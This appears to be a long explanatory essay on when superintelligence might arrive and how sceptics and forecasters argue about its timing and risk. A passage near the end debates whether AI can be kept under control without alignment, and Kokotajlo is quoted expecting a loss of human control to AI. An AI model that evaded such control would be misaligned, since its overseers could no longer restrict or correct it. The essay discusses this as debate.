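The driving example is limited evidence against an early date, because a superintelligence could be terrible at driving. LeCun also accepts that language models are good at coding and mathematics, which make up a lot of AI research. If they are good enough at that research, they could help to invent the world models he thinks are necessary. He could then be right that language models will never become superintelligent and still be wrong about the date. His argument implies a long delay only if language models won't be much help in finding their replacement.

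In a talk in October 2024, LeCun said that getting the replacement to work would take years, if not a decade. That implies a date somewhere around the early or mid 2030s, though the research could easily take longer. He isn't a neutral judge, because in June 2026 he was raising $1 billion for his alternative, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*. He needs investors to believe that language models will fail, just as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic need them to believe the opposite.

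Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised neural networks for decades, argues instead that they do well on problems similar to their training examples but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. He thinks this is also why they state falsehoods so fluently, and that they need to be combined with *symbolic* methods, which are programs that apply explicit rules to explicit facts, as a calculator or a database does. He publicly bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would not be able to do most of the tasks on a list of ten. One was learning the basics of almost any new video game within a few hours, which is close to what Erdil now predicts.

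In July 2025 Marcus argued that two new models, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, had vindicated him, because they did much better when they could write and run programs. He may have been right. But companies added those tools to language models quite quickly, without a new theory of intelligence. If the other missing pieces are as easy to add, his criticism of pure neural networks could be correct and superintelligence could still be delayed by only a year or two. His argument supports a date decades away only if some of those pieces are much harder to add.

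Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a milder version of this view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he regards roughly 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies made progress by building bigger models, and expects a new age of research from 2026. He guessed in the interview that an AI able to learn as people do, and then surpass them, was 5 to 20 years away, which means 2030 to 2045. Believing that scaling isn't enough is therefore compatible with both the early and the late view.

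### The AAAI survey and what has happened since

Articles about the limits of AI often cite a March 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The panel surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose during 2025 from 2% (or 24% if one counts o3, which OpenAI had announced in December 2024) to 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the best score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%. In 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. The respondents answered before all of this, so the survey can't show what they would think today.

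The wording of the question makes it hard to say whether the majority was wrong. Much recent progress came from *reasoning models*, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. If that counts as scaling a current approach, the approach had much more room to improve than most respondents probably thought. If it counts as a new method, the majority may have been literally correct, but the new method arrived almost immediately. The survey is evidence for a late date only if new methods take a long time to find.

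The question also covered only one way of making progress, scaling. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind scientist, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling, new technical paradigms, better coordination between AI agents, and recursive self-improvement. Someone could share the respondents' doubt that scaling could reach AGI and still expect superintelligence before 2030 by one of the other routes.

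### Messy work and slow feedback

Even if current methods can learn any job in principle, they may learn some jobs slowly. AI has improved fastest at tasks where a computer can easily check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at certain easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years or even decades. It still put the chance of AI fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit under 30%, which was nearly double the previous estimate but left later dates more likely.

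The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. In the best attempts to measure it, researchers have had AI run simulated vending machines, organise live events, and manage a real café and a real shop, where it must deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with complex tasks of this kind, but Wiblin also notes that opinion can change quickly. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later.

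Some feedback is slow however clever the learner is. An AI learning to manage two-year building projects could run a thousand copies on a thousand projects at once, but no copy would find out how its decisions turned out until the two years were up. If the AI needed ten rounds of trial and error, it would take 20 years to learn the job, but it would take only two if it could learn from existing records and one round of practice.

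This argument can support a delay of a few years or of decades, depending on how efficiently AI comes to learn from experience. Kokotajlo expects that efficiency to improve quickly once AI does the research. The late view also requires slow feedback to be necessary for superintelligence itself. An AI could be better than any human at planning a drug trial and still have to wait years for the results, but that wait would delay the new drug, not the superintelligence.

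### Why growth in computing may slow around 2030

Companies have improved AI partly by using more computing power, and most of that increase has come from spending more money. Erdil put spending on NVIDIA's AI chips at about $100 billion in 2024. If that spending doubled every year, it would pass $10 trillion in 2031 and roughly equal the world economy's present output by 2034. Erdil considers $10 trillion a year generous even for 2045. Spending growth therefore has to slow around the start of the 2030s, unless AI has made the world much richer by then.

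Physical limits point to a similar date. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that companies could keep enlarging their biggest training runs about fourfold a year until 2030, and that electricity and chip manufacturing would be the tightest constraints. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so companies can't remove those constraints quickly just by spending more.

Computing power would keep growing after that because chips get cheaper. Erdil's figures for 2024 and 2045 imply that a dollar buys roughly 30% more computing each year. While spending doubles every year, total computing grows about 2.6 times a year. Once spending levels off, the same growth takes about three and a half years.

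This argument gives no date for superintelligence. It implies that if superintelligence hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, it becomes less likely to arrive in any particular year after that, which is one reason so many forecasts have a long right tail. People who expect superintelligence sooner can accept the whole argument. The AI Futures Project's forecasts allow for such limits, but the group thinks AI will probably automate AI research before those limits matter much.

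### How many chips it takes to replace everyone

Erdil also thinks that running the AI will take far more chips than most people expect. He disputes the common assumption that once AI can do a task, it does it much faster and more cheaply than a person. His argument relies on *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that many things that are hard for people are easy for computers, and the reverse. Evolution never adapted the brain for arithmetic, so computers beat it by a factor of billions. In 2025 he put their speed advantage at a factor of about a thousand in translation and less than ten in longer tasks such as online research. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves on to work that brains do well.

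He therefore assumes that automating all remote work will at first take at least as much computing as the brains now doing it. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. All of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 could perform about 4 × 10²¹, equal to four million brains. By 2045, with spending of $10 trillion a year, the total might be 10²⁶, more than ten times that of all human brains. If computing grew at a steady rate between those dates, chips would match all human brains around 2040. That fits Erdil's new median, though he hasn't said that he derived it this way. The brain estimate is also very uncertain, and an error of a factor of ten would move the date by four or five years.

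In early 2025, the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each high-end chip, close to the world's average output per person. Erdil takes this as evidence that AI doesn't yet use computing more productively than people do. He acknowledges the counterarguments that a company can train an AI once and run many copies, and that it can use scarce chips to replace the most productive workers first.

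The second of these seems important for the date of superintelligence. Replacing every remote worker might need billions of brains' worth of chips, but the companies employ only thousands of AI researchers, and four million brains' worth is plenty to replace them. Erdil's calculation is a good reason to expect full automation to take decades. It is a reason to expect superintelligence to take that long only if he is also right that a small population of automated AI researchers can't build it on its own.

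### If the money runs out early

Spending could also fall well before it reaches any physical limit. Constantin reports that LeCun warned in June 2026 of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices. *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing included $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments. That is nearly nine times the annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined at the end of 2025, although Anthropic will presumably pay it over several years. Such commitments make it likely that suppliers will build the computers, but they also make a revenue shortfall more dangerous.

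A crash in AI investment wouldn't destroy the chips or the knowledge of how to train models. How long it delayed superintelligence would depend on how much more computing the companies still needed. After investment stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would provide two more doublings of computing in about five years, or ten in about 25. Anyone who thinks a crash would prevent superintelligence permanently would have to argue that chips will stop getting cheaper and that nobody will find a way to do more with existing ones.

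## Why sceptics of AI risk are not moved by "soon"

Predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon often don't worry people who doubt that AI is dangerous. Some don't believe the predictions, and others wouldn't worry even if they did. People hold every combination of views about when superintelligence will arrive and how dangerous it would be.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, but he expects people to merge with the machines by 2045 and become far more intelligent. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, a web page by AI Myths, disputes his predictions. Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody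 knows how to build superintelligence and that it is many major innovations away, if it is possible at all. David Mathers, who does paid work on AI forecasting, commented on the philosopher Richard Chappell's essay *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026). He thinks there probably won't be AGI within ten years, but that even a 0.5% chance would be worth worrying about.

| | Little danger from superintelligence | Enough danger to act on |
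|---|---|---|
| **Human-level AI or better by about 2030** | Kurzweil | Coxon |
| **Later, or never** | Newport | Mathers |

Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor don't fit easily into either row. They think the date a company builds a very capable AI matters much less than what people do with it afterwards.

### A claim that nothing could refute

"Superintelligence could come soon" is a very safe claim, because "could" means the speaker isn't wrong if it doesn't come. AI Myths concedes that nobody can definitively refute such speculation, since an unexpected leap might always surprise the sceptics. Nobody can refute the idea that a superintelligence already exists and is quietly playing the stock market either.

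This is a fair complaint about the word "could", but it doesn't apply to a forecast with a date and a probability. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AI will beat experts before 2029. If it doesn't, people will have good reason to trust him less. Coxon's warning has a date but no probability, so the complaint applies more to him. Newport has also taken a risk, because an arrival in 2027 would show that he was wrong.

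### Who gains from an early date

Many sceptics think the companies talk about superintelligence because it is good for business. O'Sullivan (2025) argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that technology leaders promote a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only they can protect humanity from it. An AI researcher commenting as fergusq on Chappell's essay argues that OpenAI might go bankrupt if it doesn't deliver AGI, so its leaders will say that AGI is close whatever they believe. Google and Microsoft would survive, fergusq adds, but their share prices might crash if they said AGI wasn't coming.

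Mathers replies that the companies would also have to fool investors, who lose money when they are wrong. He thinks this is possible, but finds it odd that so many serious people would pay for something with less than a one in a thousand chance of working. fergusq doubts the investors' judgment, having met some who seem not to understand the technology at all, and points to the $6.6 billion valuation reached by Lovable, a Swedish start-up whose product runs on other companies' language models. Another commenter, Yarrow Bouchard, adds that an efficient market is one that is hard to beat, and that its prices can still be wrong.

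Investment therefore seems to be weak evidence for an early date. It is better evidence that the chance is not negligible, which is all Mathers used it to argue.

The argument from self-interest also works much better against chief executives than against someone like Coxon, who gave up his job. Sceptics can have motives too. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), thinks people are drawn to Narayanan and Kapoor's view mainly because they want it to be true. She may be right, but that wouldn't show whether the view is correct.

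People can also use an early date for opposite political purposes. Coxon used one to warn people. In the same month, US President Donald Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", which is an argument for going faster. Narayanan disagrees with the premise of such a race because he doesn't think that reaching any single capability first will win a country the economic rewards.

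### Whether superintelligence is one thing

AI Myths argues that the word "superintelligence" is too loose, because if it just means being better than people at something, a pocket calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic and a sniffer dog is superintelligent at finding drugs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's stricter definition requires greatly outperforming the best human minds across many general domains. AI Myths replies that only narrow AI exists, built for one task and useless at any other. That reply is out of date, because the same language model can now write software, work on mathematics and summarise a contract, although not equally well.

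AI Myths also relies on François Chollet, an AI researcher who argues that intelligence is always specialised for some problem and some environment. A human brain would probably do badly in an octopus's body. Similarly, he argues, an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body wouldn't achieve much more than a clever person does today, because most of what limits us is outside our brains.

Narayanan has a more careful version of this objection. He distinguishes four things that people tend to run together:

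- recursive self-improvement
- humanlike AI, including human creativity
- AI that transforms the economy
- superintelligence

He thinks none of these implies any of the others. Even the first covers a huge range. At one end, an AI tries thousands of small changes to a model's design and keeps those that help, which researchers have automated for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of everyone in the world who works on AI. A company could announce "recursive self-improvement" after automating only the small changes.

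He also thinks many tasks have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) repeats two predictions that follow from this view: AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

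Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected our ancestors for skill at forecasting, so it would be strange if people had reached the limit of that skill. Narayanan and Kapoor think he missed their point, which is that human ability depends on learning and tools, not biology, and that better AI is one more tool. They argue that someone from the ancient world would find us superintelligent, though our brains are no better than theirs.

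This helps the sceptic only if the person adds enough to the tool. In chess, people working with computers once beat computers working alone, but the human partner now adds very little. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI is far ahead of people at chess, but expect few real-world tasks to be like it. If many tasks do turn out to be like chess, the phrase "people with AI" will be misleading, because the AI will be doing most of the work.

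Limits on some tasks also don't rule out superintelligence as most forecasters define it. An AI that was much better than experts at engineering, law, programming and biology would still be extraordinary if it only equalled them at predicting elections. It could also work faster and run as many copies. Because of these limits, though, there may be no clear date on which superintelligence arrives, and people should ask anyone who announces it what the AI can do.

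### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important. Narayanan expects a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution and says he isn't an AI sceptic. But he and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is something like a new species, to which the history of technology doesn't apply.

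Their main claim is that many steps lie between a more capable AI and its effects on society. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and people can intervene at each step. They divide the process into four stages, which programming illustrates. Researchers first improve the models. Companies then turn the models into products, such as coding agents. Early adopters learn to use those products, often badly at first. Finally, organisations, laws and whole industries change to suit the technology. Narayanan thinks this last stage takes decades and has barely begun, even in programming, where he guesses that companies might eventually write software for their own needs and hardly buy any.

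Narayanan's main precedent is the slow electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and left everything else alone, which brought little benefit. The gains came only when they put power wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around an assembly line, which also required new ways of training and hiring workers. He thinks companies that treat AI agents as "drop-in" replacements for staff are making the same mistake.

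#### The evidence for slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from adoption. A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new model overnight, but they may use it very little. In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan cited figures showing that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

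These figures are old by the standards of AI, and use has grown since, but they show that adoption can lag well behind capability. Adoption can also be very fast when users understand the technology and no law has to change, as it was among OpenAI's own researchers.

Reliability may explain some of the lag. If an AI agent gets 70% of tasks right, and they are always the same tasks, a company can use it for those. If it instead fails unpredictably three times in ten at every task, it is nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that the usual tests don't distinguish between these cases. When the team measured reliability separately, across about two years of models from three leading companies, it had improved by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply.

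Even reliable AI may speed up only part of a job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a working product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that writing code was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, engineers would work 1.5 times as fast. He also points out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them.

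#### What slow adoption says about the date

All this is a good argument against expecting mass unemployment the year after some breakthrough, but a much weaker one about when superintelligence will exist. Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a disappointing model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view. People who cite them as forecasters of a late arrival have misunderstood them. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related objection that Narayanan, in an interview, described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI, which sounds a lot like AGI.

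Most of the barriers are also unusually low inside AI companies. Their staff already understand the models, and they can reorganise the company without waiting for a regulator and tolerate many failed experiments. If AI research is what leads to superintelligence, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms won't delay it much, except by reducing the money available.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI's design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. Clinical trials of a cancer drug, for example, often take 10 to 15 years, though this delays the cure rather than the development of the AI that finds it.

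Narayanan and Kapoor have become more willing to discuss self-improving AI. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to it, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong about everything if it happened. In his July 2026 talk, Narayanan was willing to suppose that companies might achieve it within a year, and said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. In August, he and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In October, Narayanan was still arguing that AI is a normal technology, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

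The exception matters a lot because the AI Futures Project predicts an early, discontinuous takeoff. We can use the history of electricity to judge what to expect without a takeoff, but not how likely a takeoff is. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly off, which seems a good reason to have a second plan.

### Why an early arrival might not be dangerous

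Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety don't depend on slow adoption. Most researchers who worry about superintelligence want to solve *alignment*, which means making an AI that pursues the goals its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can rely instead on *control*, which means limiting what an AI can do regardless of its goals. They think this isn't particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Narayanan adds that AI owning and running companies would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were perfectly aligned, and he wants governments to prevent it.

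Alexander disputes this in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, along with the claims that AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The disagreement about control mostly depends on how capable the AI is. A company could plausibly restrict an AI that is a bit better than its staff, but this is harder to believe of one that is much better than all of them at finding weaknesses in computer systems and at persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can become that persuasive. Control also has to work at every company that has such an AI, including the careless ones.

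Criminals are a separate problem. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He agrees that it has had only slow effects on jobs, but he is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, which he thinks justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter in May 2026 that they had never relied on slow adoption to limit this danger, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

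These sceptics call a government intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Limits on the spread of nuclear weapons have worked to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI requires no equivalent material and that rivals can match the best models within months. They therefore prefer *resilience*, strengthening defences throughout society so that safety doesn't depend on keeping AI away from everyone dangerous. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, concludes from their argument that safety laws passed now would aim at the wrong targets.

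Resilience would be useful whenever very capable AI arrives, but improving the defences of hospitals, power stations and local governments is the sort of organisational change that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to take decades. They also acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. If very capable AI arrives early, attackers could use it at once, before the defences are ready. So even someone who expects slow adoption has a reason to care about when such AI arrives.

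Estimates of the danger differ even more than estimates of the date. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Chappell's essay, puts the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. Hinton has called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable estimate, and in April 2024 he put the risk at more than 50%, according to *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence. Hinton's lower figure is a million times Grilo's, though it covers twice as many years.

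### The argument that a small chance is enough

Chappell tries to avoid most of these disputes. He noticed that when other philosophers dismiss AI risk, he often can't tell whether they think the chance is negligible or think we should ignore it anyway. His argument is deliberately minimal:

1. People will develop superintelligence eventually, since nothing in principle prevents it. A reasonable person should give at least a 1% chance that it happens within five years.
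2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards. Even with slower progress, people might gradually lose power to AI.
3. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or of losing control. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology we can't be confident of surviving is enough to count.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent research and precautions. He doesn't say which precautions, because he is only trying to persuade people who think the subject isn't worth discussing. To reject the argument, a sceptic has to say that 1% is too high, that superintelligence is very unlikely to be dangerous, or that a risk of this size doesn't call for urgent action, since it isn't enough to show that superintelligence probably won't come soon.

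#### Is 1% too high?

fergusq thinks it is. Out of all the decades in which someone might invent superintelligence, any particular one has a chance of well under 1%, so we need strong evidence to think that ours is special. fergusq doesn't think rapid progress is strong evidence. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's proposed computer, the Analytical Engine, could do. Progress must have looked very fast to her, but about a hundred years passed before anyone built ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer.

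Chappell replies that superintelligence is much more likely in some decades than in others. He thinks it is unlikely to come before AI shows impressive progress, or centuries after. A decade with extraordinary progress, in which many experts take the possibility seriously, should get far more than an equal share of the probability. Lovelace, too, should have allowed a small chance of rapid progress, even if she was 99% sure that it would stall.

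Mathers offers a calculation based on assumptions favourable to the sceptic. If the chance of AGI in the next hundred years is only 25%, spreading it evenly gives 2.5% per decade. Mathers then divides by five, in case AGI is less likely in the next decade than in later ones, which leaves 0.5%. That is below Chappell's threshold, but Mathers still thinks it is worth worrying about.

Getting to 0.002% from the same starting point requires dividing by 1,250 instead of five. fergusq would justify this by arguing that current methods are irrelevant to superintelligence and that nobody knows what would replace them. That might be right, but it requires a lot of confidence on a question where many experts disagree. It also seems harder to defend now than when fergusq wrote in January 2026, because AI has since started to speed up AI research.

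#### Can anyone test a small probability?

Bouchard objects that nobody could ever find out whether 2% or 0.002% was the better estimate. If ten years pass without AGI, both forecasters can say that they expected this. Bouchard argues that someone who said 20% or even 60% could say the same.

This is nearly right about small probabilities but not about large ones. If a decade passes without AGI, someone who gave AGI a 60% chance had given that outcome only 40%, whereas the 0.002% forecaster had given it almost 100%. We should therefore shift our relative trust by a factor of 2.5 towards the second forecaster. If the first forecaster had said 2%, the factor would be only 1.02. If these two forecasters kept giving the same chances each decade, it would take nearly 1,500 years without AGI for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one. If AGI did arrive, the evidence would favour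 the higher estimate by 1,000 to one, but by then it would be too late to take precautions.

Bouchard also worries that the argument would apply to other beliefs. More than a billion people, including many scientists, believe in Hinduism, and the stakes would be very high if it were true, so Bouchard asks whether everyone should give it at least a 1% chance. Mathers answers that AGI doesn't conflict with known physics, and that large companies with a record of technical success are trying to build it. This seems a good enough answer to the comparison, but it doesn't provide a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anybody can produce one that is fit for purpose. In 2024 they argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to inform policy and make speculation look like measurement.

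#### What difference the number makes

The following figures are illustrations, not forecasts. They are based on a population of 8 billion and a 10% chance that everyone dies if superintelligence arrives, so expected deaths are 8 billion × 10% × the chance of arrival. For simplicity, the table treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

| Chance of arrival within ten years | Where the chance comes from | Expected deaths |
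|---|---|---|
| 1% | Chappell's threshold | 8 million |
| 0.5% | Mathers's cautious calculation | 4 million |
| 0.002% | Bouchard's example of a very low estimate | 16,000 |

The first figure is 500 times the last, entirely because of a probability that nobody can check directly. The first would make superintelligence one of the most serious problems in the world, while the last, about 1,600 deaths a year, is fewer than many ordinary dangers cause.

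The 10% matters just as much, and nobody can check it either. If Grilo accepted a 1% chance of arrival, his total risk of one in ten million would imply that superintelligence causes extinction at most once in 100,000 times. Expected deaths would then be at most 800, compared with the 8 million above for the same chance of arrival. Greater confidence in an early date would therefore hardly move him. Even if he were certain that superintelligence would arrive this decade, expected deaths would be only 80,000.

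A decision also depends on how much the precautions help. If spending $1 billion cut the risk by a hundredth, it would save 80,000 expected lives at $12,500 each given a 1% chance of arrival, or 160 at $6.25 million each given a 0.002% chance. US government agencies often value a life saved at more than $10 million, so they might approve the spending even at the lower chance. A charity that can save a life for a few thousand dollars would turn it down at either. fergusq would turn it down too, arguing that people can't usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist, and that companies, universities and governments already spend a lot on AI safety. Mathers thinks society should spend something on the risk, but that doesn't make it the best use of the next donation, and he gives to animal welfare, not AI safety.

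### When the two sides wanted the same thing

In 2015 Scott Alexander collected the views of AI researchers in a blog post, *AI Researchers on AI Risk*. He found that sceptics and believers hardly disagreed about what to do. Both thought a few bright people should start work on the problem, and neither wanted anyone to panic or ban AI research.

That agreement was possible because the proposal was cheap. Paying a few researchers is worthwhile whether superintelligence is ten years away or fifty, and whether the chance of disaster is 10% or 0.1%. Some people who now expect superintelligence soon want companies to pause or slow down, which could cost those companies a lot of money and delay any benefits from the technology. A sceptic who would have accepted the 2015 proposal without disputing the estimates therefore has good reason to dispute them now.

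In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what they agree on. They thought even the relatively easy policies that both sides support would be very hard to put into practice.

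## How "could come relatively soon" is turned into years

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both agree that it "could come relatively soon". "Could" doesn't specify a probability, and "come" doesn't specify which milestone counts or whether it's enough for the AI to exist in a company's lab. "Relatively soon" depends on what the speaker is comparing it with. Ten years is a very long time for a company planning its next model, a quarter of a working life for a student, and hardly any time in the history of technology.

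A forecast's date can get attached to the wrong event even within a single conversation. In November Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believes AI is likely to kill us all within the next few years. Kokotajlo corrected him. He thinks people will probably have lost control to AI in a couple of years, unless the companies slow down substantially, but he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then.

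### A rule for "could"

Let F(T) be the chance, according to some forecaster, that a particular milestone arrives by year T. A listener accepts that it "could" come by then if

F(T) ≥ p

where p is the lowest probability for which the listener thinks "could" is a fair word. The earliest year that passes this test is the date the listener takes away.

Listeners can draw different dates from the same forecast, such as that of the invented forecaster whose median was the end of 2032. A listener with a threshold of 5% would conclude that the milestone could come by 2027. One with a threshold of 15% would say 2028, and one with a threshold of 50% would say 2032. Someone who wants to be 90% sure before using a date would say 2100.

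People rarely state their threshold, and it reasonably depends on the stakes. In *Broad timelines* Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as if it won't erupt, though the same person might ignore a 20% chance of rain.

A speaker and a listener can misunderstand each other when they have different thresholds and neither knows it. In *Words of estimative probability*, Collins recounts how Sherman Kent, who helped to run the CIA's Office of National Estimates, discovered this with the phrase "serious possibility". Kent took it to mean about a 65% chance of an attack. When he asked members of the Board of National Estimates what it meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He concluded that they should have used numbers.

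On average, people prefer to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers. One possible reason is that a vague forecast is harder to prove wrong.

### What people mean by "possible" and "can"

Psychologists have measured the gap between what speakers mean by such words and what listeners understand. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, used a method that later experiments copied. In a typical version, people see a bar chart of how long a brand of computer battery lasted in tests, then complete a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last for … hours". Most choose a value at the top of the range, which only 5–10% of the batteries reached. If the sentence begins "It is certain", they choose one at the bottom.

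Yet when people translate "possible" directly into a percentage, they typically say about 50% (the average was 52.6% in a pretest for the 2013 study). A speaker may therefore use the word for something with a one-in-ten chance and leave the listener thinking it's as likely as not. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013) reports the same pattern for "can", which people use to predict extreme outcomes that they nonetheless believe are probable.

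The gap even appears within one person. In experiments on climate forecasts, Juanchich and Sirota gave people a distribution of sea level rises. Participants chose 45 cm as a "possible" rise, although it had a frequency of only 10%, and then estimated its chance at 50%. Poor numeracy doesn't seem to explain this, because people who are good with numbers show the same preference for extreme values.

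If people treat dates in the same way, the error can be converted into years. The invented forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival by the middle of 2028. If she calls arrival by then "possible" and her audience takes that to mean a 50% chance, they place her median four and a half years too early.

The audience also affects which extreme a speaker chooses. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people talking to a prospective landlord named the highest rent a flat could fetch, while people talking to a prospective tenant named the lowest. When the question is how soon something could happen, the striking extreme is often a small number of days or years. An expert warning a government about superintelligence would then naturally name an early date, without being dishonest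 or expecting superintelligence to come that soon.

#### Limits of these experiments

The preference for extreme values seems to depend on particular words. In the 2023 study's first experiment, 114 British residents could choose both the probability word and the number. Only about 15% of their usable statements were about extreme values, and most people predicted the most common outcome. So an interviewer who asks when superintelligence "could" arrive will probably get an earlier year than one who asks for a best guess. However, the participants overestimated the chance of the outcome they had chosen, even when it was the most common one.

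The other reason is that a battery life of exactly 3.5 hours is a single outcome, whereas "by 2028" includes every earlier date. If participants had silently added "at least" or "at most" to their predictions, some of their high percentages would have been correct. Juanchich and colleagues found that only a minority read the predictions that way, and that those who did didn't give higher estimates. But a forecast that explicitly says "by" might still produce a smaller error. The experiments also tested words for probability, so they didn't measure how many years people take "soon" to mean.

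In the last three experiments, people judged extreme predictions and most-likely predictions to be equally correct, but found the most-likely ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting. A newspaper that wants readers therefore has a reason to print the earliest date an expert will accept.

#### When several experts say it

People can also take a vague forecast to mean something stronger when they hear it from several sources. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, 2022) describes experiments by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which two advisers judged how likely a stock was to rise. Most listeners who heard "60–69%" from both advisers settled on the same range, but many who heard "rather likely" from both concluded that a rise was "quite likely" or even "very likely".

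Two advisers who have read the same report don't provide twice the evidence, so listeners are usually right not to add up their numbers. The same caution should apply to words. Several AI researchers who say that superintelligence "could" come soon may all be reacting to METR's report on Anthropic. These experiments didn't test the word "could", but a reader who has seen it in ten headlines should at least check whether the experts had different reasons for saying it.

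### One forecast for "next year" and "not this century"

A wide forecast can support statements that seem to contradict each other, as two from January 2026 show. Kokotajlo's reported 10th percentile for superintelligence was 2027 and his 90th was 2195, while Lifland's were 2028 and 2165. Both men have since moved their forecasts earlier.

For a listener whose threshold is 10%, it was fair to say in January 2026 that superintelligence could come next year, because Kokotajlo's forecast gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. It was equally fair to say that it might not come this century, because his forecast also gave at least a 10% chance that it wouldn't arrive by 2195. Lifland's forecast supports the second statement too, but supports the first only if 2027 is changed to 2028.

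If the listener's threshold is 50%, neither statement meets it on Kokotajlo's or Lifland's estimates. That listener would want a median date. For TED-AI, a somewhat easier milestone, the medians were December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland.

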